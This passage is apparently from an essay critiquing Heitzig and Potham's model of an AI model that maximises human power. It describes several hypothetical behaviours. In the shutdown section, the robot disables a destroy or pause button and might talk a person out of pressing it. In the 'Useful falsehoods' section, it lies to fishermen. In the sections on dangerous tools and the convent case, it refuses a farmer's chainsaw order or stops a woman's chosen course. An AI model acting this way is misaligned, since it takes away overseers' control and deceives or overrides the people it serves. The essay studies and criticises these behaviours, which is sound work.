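In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?*, Gerald Dworkin (1982) argued that an extra option can leave people worse off even though nobody has to take it. Parents who can test a pregnancy for Down's syndrome have a choice that earlier parents lacked. If they continue the pregnancy, other people may hold them responsible for the child's condition. Declining the test doesn't put them back in the earlier parents' position, because declining is now a choice too. Extra options can also invite threats. Having the key to the safe lets a night cashier do more, but it also gives robbers a reason to threaten the cashier.

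Psychologists have studied a different problem, the difficulty of choosing from many options. For *When Choice is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only about 3 percent of those who stopped there bought jam, compared with about 30 percent at the smaller one.

Later work doesn't support a general rule that long menus are harmful. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 studies and found an average effect of almost zero. Longer menus helped in some studies and hurt in others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) identified four factors that explain the difference: the difficulty of the task, the complexity of the options, people's uncertainty about their own preferences, and whether they needed to choose or were only browsing. Most of these studies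 concern shopping and measure only short-term effects, so they provide little evidence about careers or marriages.

In *Do we have too much choice?*, Schmidt (2025) considers this evidence and rejects the view that more choice matters only up to about the level well-off people in rich liberal countries already have. He argues that the remedy is often to organise the options better. An online shop with 75 million products would be almost useless if customers had to click through them one by one, but categories and a search box make it manageable.

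Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to avoid overwhelming people, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. In their Proposition 7, the robot decides how many options, *k*, to offer to a person who follows a Boltzmann policy. Each option attains a different goal. The wrong options compete with the right one for her attention, so:

chance that she picks the option she wants = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

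Her individual power is log₂ of *k* times this chance raised to the power ζ. It is highest when:

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, this gives about 1.7 options if β is 1, or two in practice, and about 19 if β is 3.

| Options offered | Individual power, β = 1 (bits) | Individual power, β = 3 (bits) | Chance of picking the wanted option, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 95% |
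| 5 | −0.29 | 1.80 | 83% |
| 19 | −1.61 | 2.40 | 53% |
| 100 | −3.81 | 1.51 | 17% |

Even with the supposedly best number of options, the more capable chooser picks the wrong one almost half the time. The result depends on ζ. With ζ = 1.5, the robot would offer her 38 options and she would pick the right one 35 percent of the time. With ζ = 3, it would offer 9 or 10 and she would be right about 70 percent of the time.

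The shorter menu can also make her less likely to get what she wants. Suppose a kitchen can cook 100 dishes, she is equally likely to want any of them, and β is 3. If the robot lists all 100, she gets the dish she wants 17 percent of the time. If it lists 19 without knowing her tastes, her dish is on the menu 19 percent of the time, and she picks it in 53 percent of those cases, so she gets it only 10 percent of the time. The robot's measure still shows a gain because it ranks a few fairly reliable goals above many unreliable ones. A waiter who knew her tastes could shorten the menu without this loss.

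Sorting the menu helps even if nobody knows her tastes. In the same model, she picks the right dish from a single list of 16 about 57 percent of the time. If the robot arranges the dishes in four groups of four, and she picks a group and then a dish, she succeeds about 76 percent of the time. This supports Schmidt's point about categories. Proposition 7 covers only the number of options. The person in it feels no regret or blame, and she has to pick one of the options, whereas most shoppers at the large jam display bought nothing.

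### Withholding dangerous things

Some options threaten a person's later ability to choose. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to weigh the power a dangerous object gives someone now against the power he may lose by harming himself with it. It would supply the object only if it thought he most probably wouldn't come to harm. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis.

Suppose a farmer asks the robot to order a chainsaw. He has 3 bits of power without it and would have 3.2 with it, but a serious accident would leave him with 2 for the rest of his life. With ξ = η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per month, the robot orders the saw only if the monthly chance of such an accident is below about 1 in 760. The calculation takes account of his training, which affects the chance of an accident, but not of how much he enjoys the work or how much risk he is willing to take for it.

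Paternalism usually means overriding people's wishes for the sake of their welfare, but here the justification is their future ability. Schmidt argues similarly that restricting smoking, which kills up to half of smokers, removes an option today but may leave people with more freedom over their whole lives. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to judge how pleasant or worthwhile smoking is. But it applies equally to a climber on a dangerous mountain and a woman who gives her brother a kidney, and both may fully understand the risk and still think it worth taking.

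Rawls also allows some paternalism, but he puts the person's own preferences first. The parties in the original position would want protection in case their rational powers failed, so they would authorise others to act for them and, if necessary, override their present wishes. Those others must be guided by the person's settled preferences as far as they know them, and may turn to the theory of primary goods only when they don't. They must also be able to argue that the person will accept their decision once he can reason again.

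Rawls turns to all-purpose means only as a last resort, when deciding for somebody who can't decide for himself. Heitzig and Potham's robot applies its measure even to a sober adult, without consulting his settled preferences. A designer could require it to fulfil an informed adult's request unless the request endangered somebody else. Some avoidable accidents would then happen, including some to people who would later have been grateful for a refusal.

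### Asking before acting

A person can also lose options through a slip of the tongue. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 8 concerns a robot that waits for confirmation before it obeys. The person wants either A or B and makes a mistake with probability ε each time she speaks. The robot commits itself in advance to act once she has given the same order *k* times in a row. If she contradicts herself, they start again. Her capability to get what she wants is:

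C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

If a person makes mistakes 10 percent of the time and γ = 0.99, C is 0.891 when the robot obeys at once, 0.964 when it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 when it asks for two, so it asks once. If she makes mistakes 30 percent of the time, two confirmations are best. At 48 percent, one confirmation is best again, because she so often fails to confirm a correct order. A robot that maximised empowerment would never ask, because it doesn't consider human mistakes.

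This is sensible behaviour, but the number of confirmations depends only on her error rate and on how much she minds delay, so the formula treats an order for coffee the same as an order to transfer somebody's savings. With γ = 0.9, for example, the robot would obey at once even though she is wrong one time in ten.

The proposition also assumes a robot that cares only about the person's present power. A robot that cares about the future has another reason to delay. Heitzig and Potham point out that obeying an irreversible order removes the person's ability to change her mind, so waiting leaves her with the decision for longer. They expect the robot to obey eventually, because otherwise she could not attain the goal at all. The example of the couple who want a child shows that this reason to obey may be too weak, because losing one goal out of 16 is a smaller loss than the parents' loss of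 half their goals.

### Who may switch it off?

An assistant that greatly increases people's power has a reason to keep itself running. In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person has *y* bits of power while the robot is active and *x* bits otherwise. A working pause button adds 1 bit, since she can then decide whether the robot runs, and a working destroy button adds another. The robot predicts that she will pause it with probability *p* and destroy it with probability *q* whenever she can. Heitzig and Potham conclude that it will usually disable the destroy button, and will leave the pause button enabled unless *p*, *q* or *y* − *x* is too large.

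They estimate that the pause button is worth enabling if pγ(y − x) is less than 1. In their numerical example, the robot gives the person 10 extra bits and tolerates the pause button if *p* is below about 1 in 11. The proof seems to contain a mistake, however. Their objective turns *y* bits into a shortfall that halves with each extra bit when ξ and η are 1, but the proof uses a power of *y*, which falls much more slowly. If we follow the definition, the condition becomes:

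p < 1 / [γ(2^(y − x) − 1)]

The table compares the two conditions with γ = 0.99.

| Extra bits from the robot (y − x) | Highest *p* by the published estimate | Highest *p* by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The general conclusion still holds for people who depend on the robot only a little. But someone who gets 10 bits from it would lose the pause button if the robot predicted that she would use it more than about once in a thousand times.

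The robot leaves the destroy button on in fewer cases than the pause button because destruction is permanent. If the robot provides 2 extra bits and the person pauses it a tenth of the time, it leaves the pause button on. Under the corrected calculation, it leaves the destroy button on only if the chance of her pressing it at any step is below about 1 in 1,000.

In both cases, the robot values the button only as one more thing the person can do, not as protection against the robot's own mistakes. Someone who distrusts the robot, and would therefore press the button often, is the most likely to lose the button. An assistant that is unsure of a person's aims can treat her reaching for the button as evidence that it is about to do something she doesn't want. A robot that ignores people's actual goals can't draw this conclusion. Developers could put the button beyond the robot's control, but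 the robot might still have a reason to talk her out of pressing it.

### Depending on the assistant

The difference *y* − *x* measures how much a person depends on the robot. A large difference corresponds to difficulty functioning without AI, one of the warning signs that Sharma and colleagues listed for AI conversations.

Suppose a robot can help a man who has lost his sight either by doing everything for him or by teaching him to manage alone. If it does everything for him, he has 3 bits when it is available and none when it isn't. If it teaches him, he has 2 bits either way. A robot that expects always to be available will do everything for him. With ξ = η = 1, it will teach him only if it expects to be unavailable more than a seventh of the time.

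Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might stop working, with a failure rate above 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor. If the failure is permanent and γ is 0.99, a rate of 1 percent per step makes the robot plan as if it will be absent for about half of its discounted future. That is more than enough to make it teach the blind man. But this assumption is again deliberately pessimistic, and it could lead the robot to spend the man's time on lessons he will never need.

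They also suggest a harsher assumption, that the robot may become corrupted and start to minimise people's power. A robot that planned for this would have a reason to leave people with defences that it could not later remove. It might even keep the destroy button working, because people would gain power by destroying a corrupted robot. The proof of Proposition 10 does not include this possibility.

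### Useful falsehoods

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about one another. It could have reason to when accurate beliefs would leave people less able to attain their goals. Suppose two men fish the same lake, and each will overfish unless he thinks the other would report him. Neither would. If the robot tells each man that the other is keeping watch, the fish recover and both men can attain more goals for as long as they believe it.

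They are unsure whether to call this undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased people's total power by its own measure. They suggest penalising the robot for any difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts. This would discourage lies and encourage the robot to share its predictions. But the robot could still lie if the gain in power were large enough to outweigh the penalty, and the penalty doesn't cover lies about other matters, such as how many fish are left.

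Rawls requires principles of justice to be public, which means that citizens know them and know that others accept them too. This rules out from the start any arrangement that works only while citizens are mistaken about one another, however large their shares of primary goods become. But none of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires people's beliefs to be true.

### Goods that people can decline

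Rawls replied that nobody has to accept more primary goods, and he applied this to liberty too: "nor does a person suffer from a greater liberty". Dworkin disagreed about liberty. Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice* that everyone gets the same liberties, so a person can object to one she never uses. If everybody may pollute a river, a woman who swims in it can be harmed by other people's pollution even if she doesn't pollute it herself. Rawls's answer is more convincing for income, which a citizen can give away.

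A person can decline a good only if whoever provides it accepts the refusal. Rawls's difference principle maximises the share of the least advantaged, but it doesn't require anyone to keep each citizen's holdings high. If a woman gives her inheritance to a convent and takes vows, she has less wealth and fewer careers open to her. An assistant that maximises her power would have a reason to stop her, though the difference principle gives no official a duty to do so.

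The difficulty remains when a designer uses the measure as a limit instead of a target. Heitzig and Potham's limit for personal assistants, which protects aggregate power, could forbid the assistant to drive her to the convent. The designer would have to distinguish options the assistant takes from her from those she gives up. One way would be to score the assistant on the options she had when she decided, and ignore how many she kept afterwards. The assistant would then get credit for making both the convent and the career available, and lose nothing when she chose the convent. The designer would still need to prevent the assistant from influencing her choice, and decide how sure it must be that she meant what she said.
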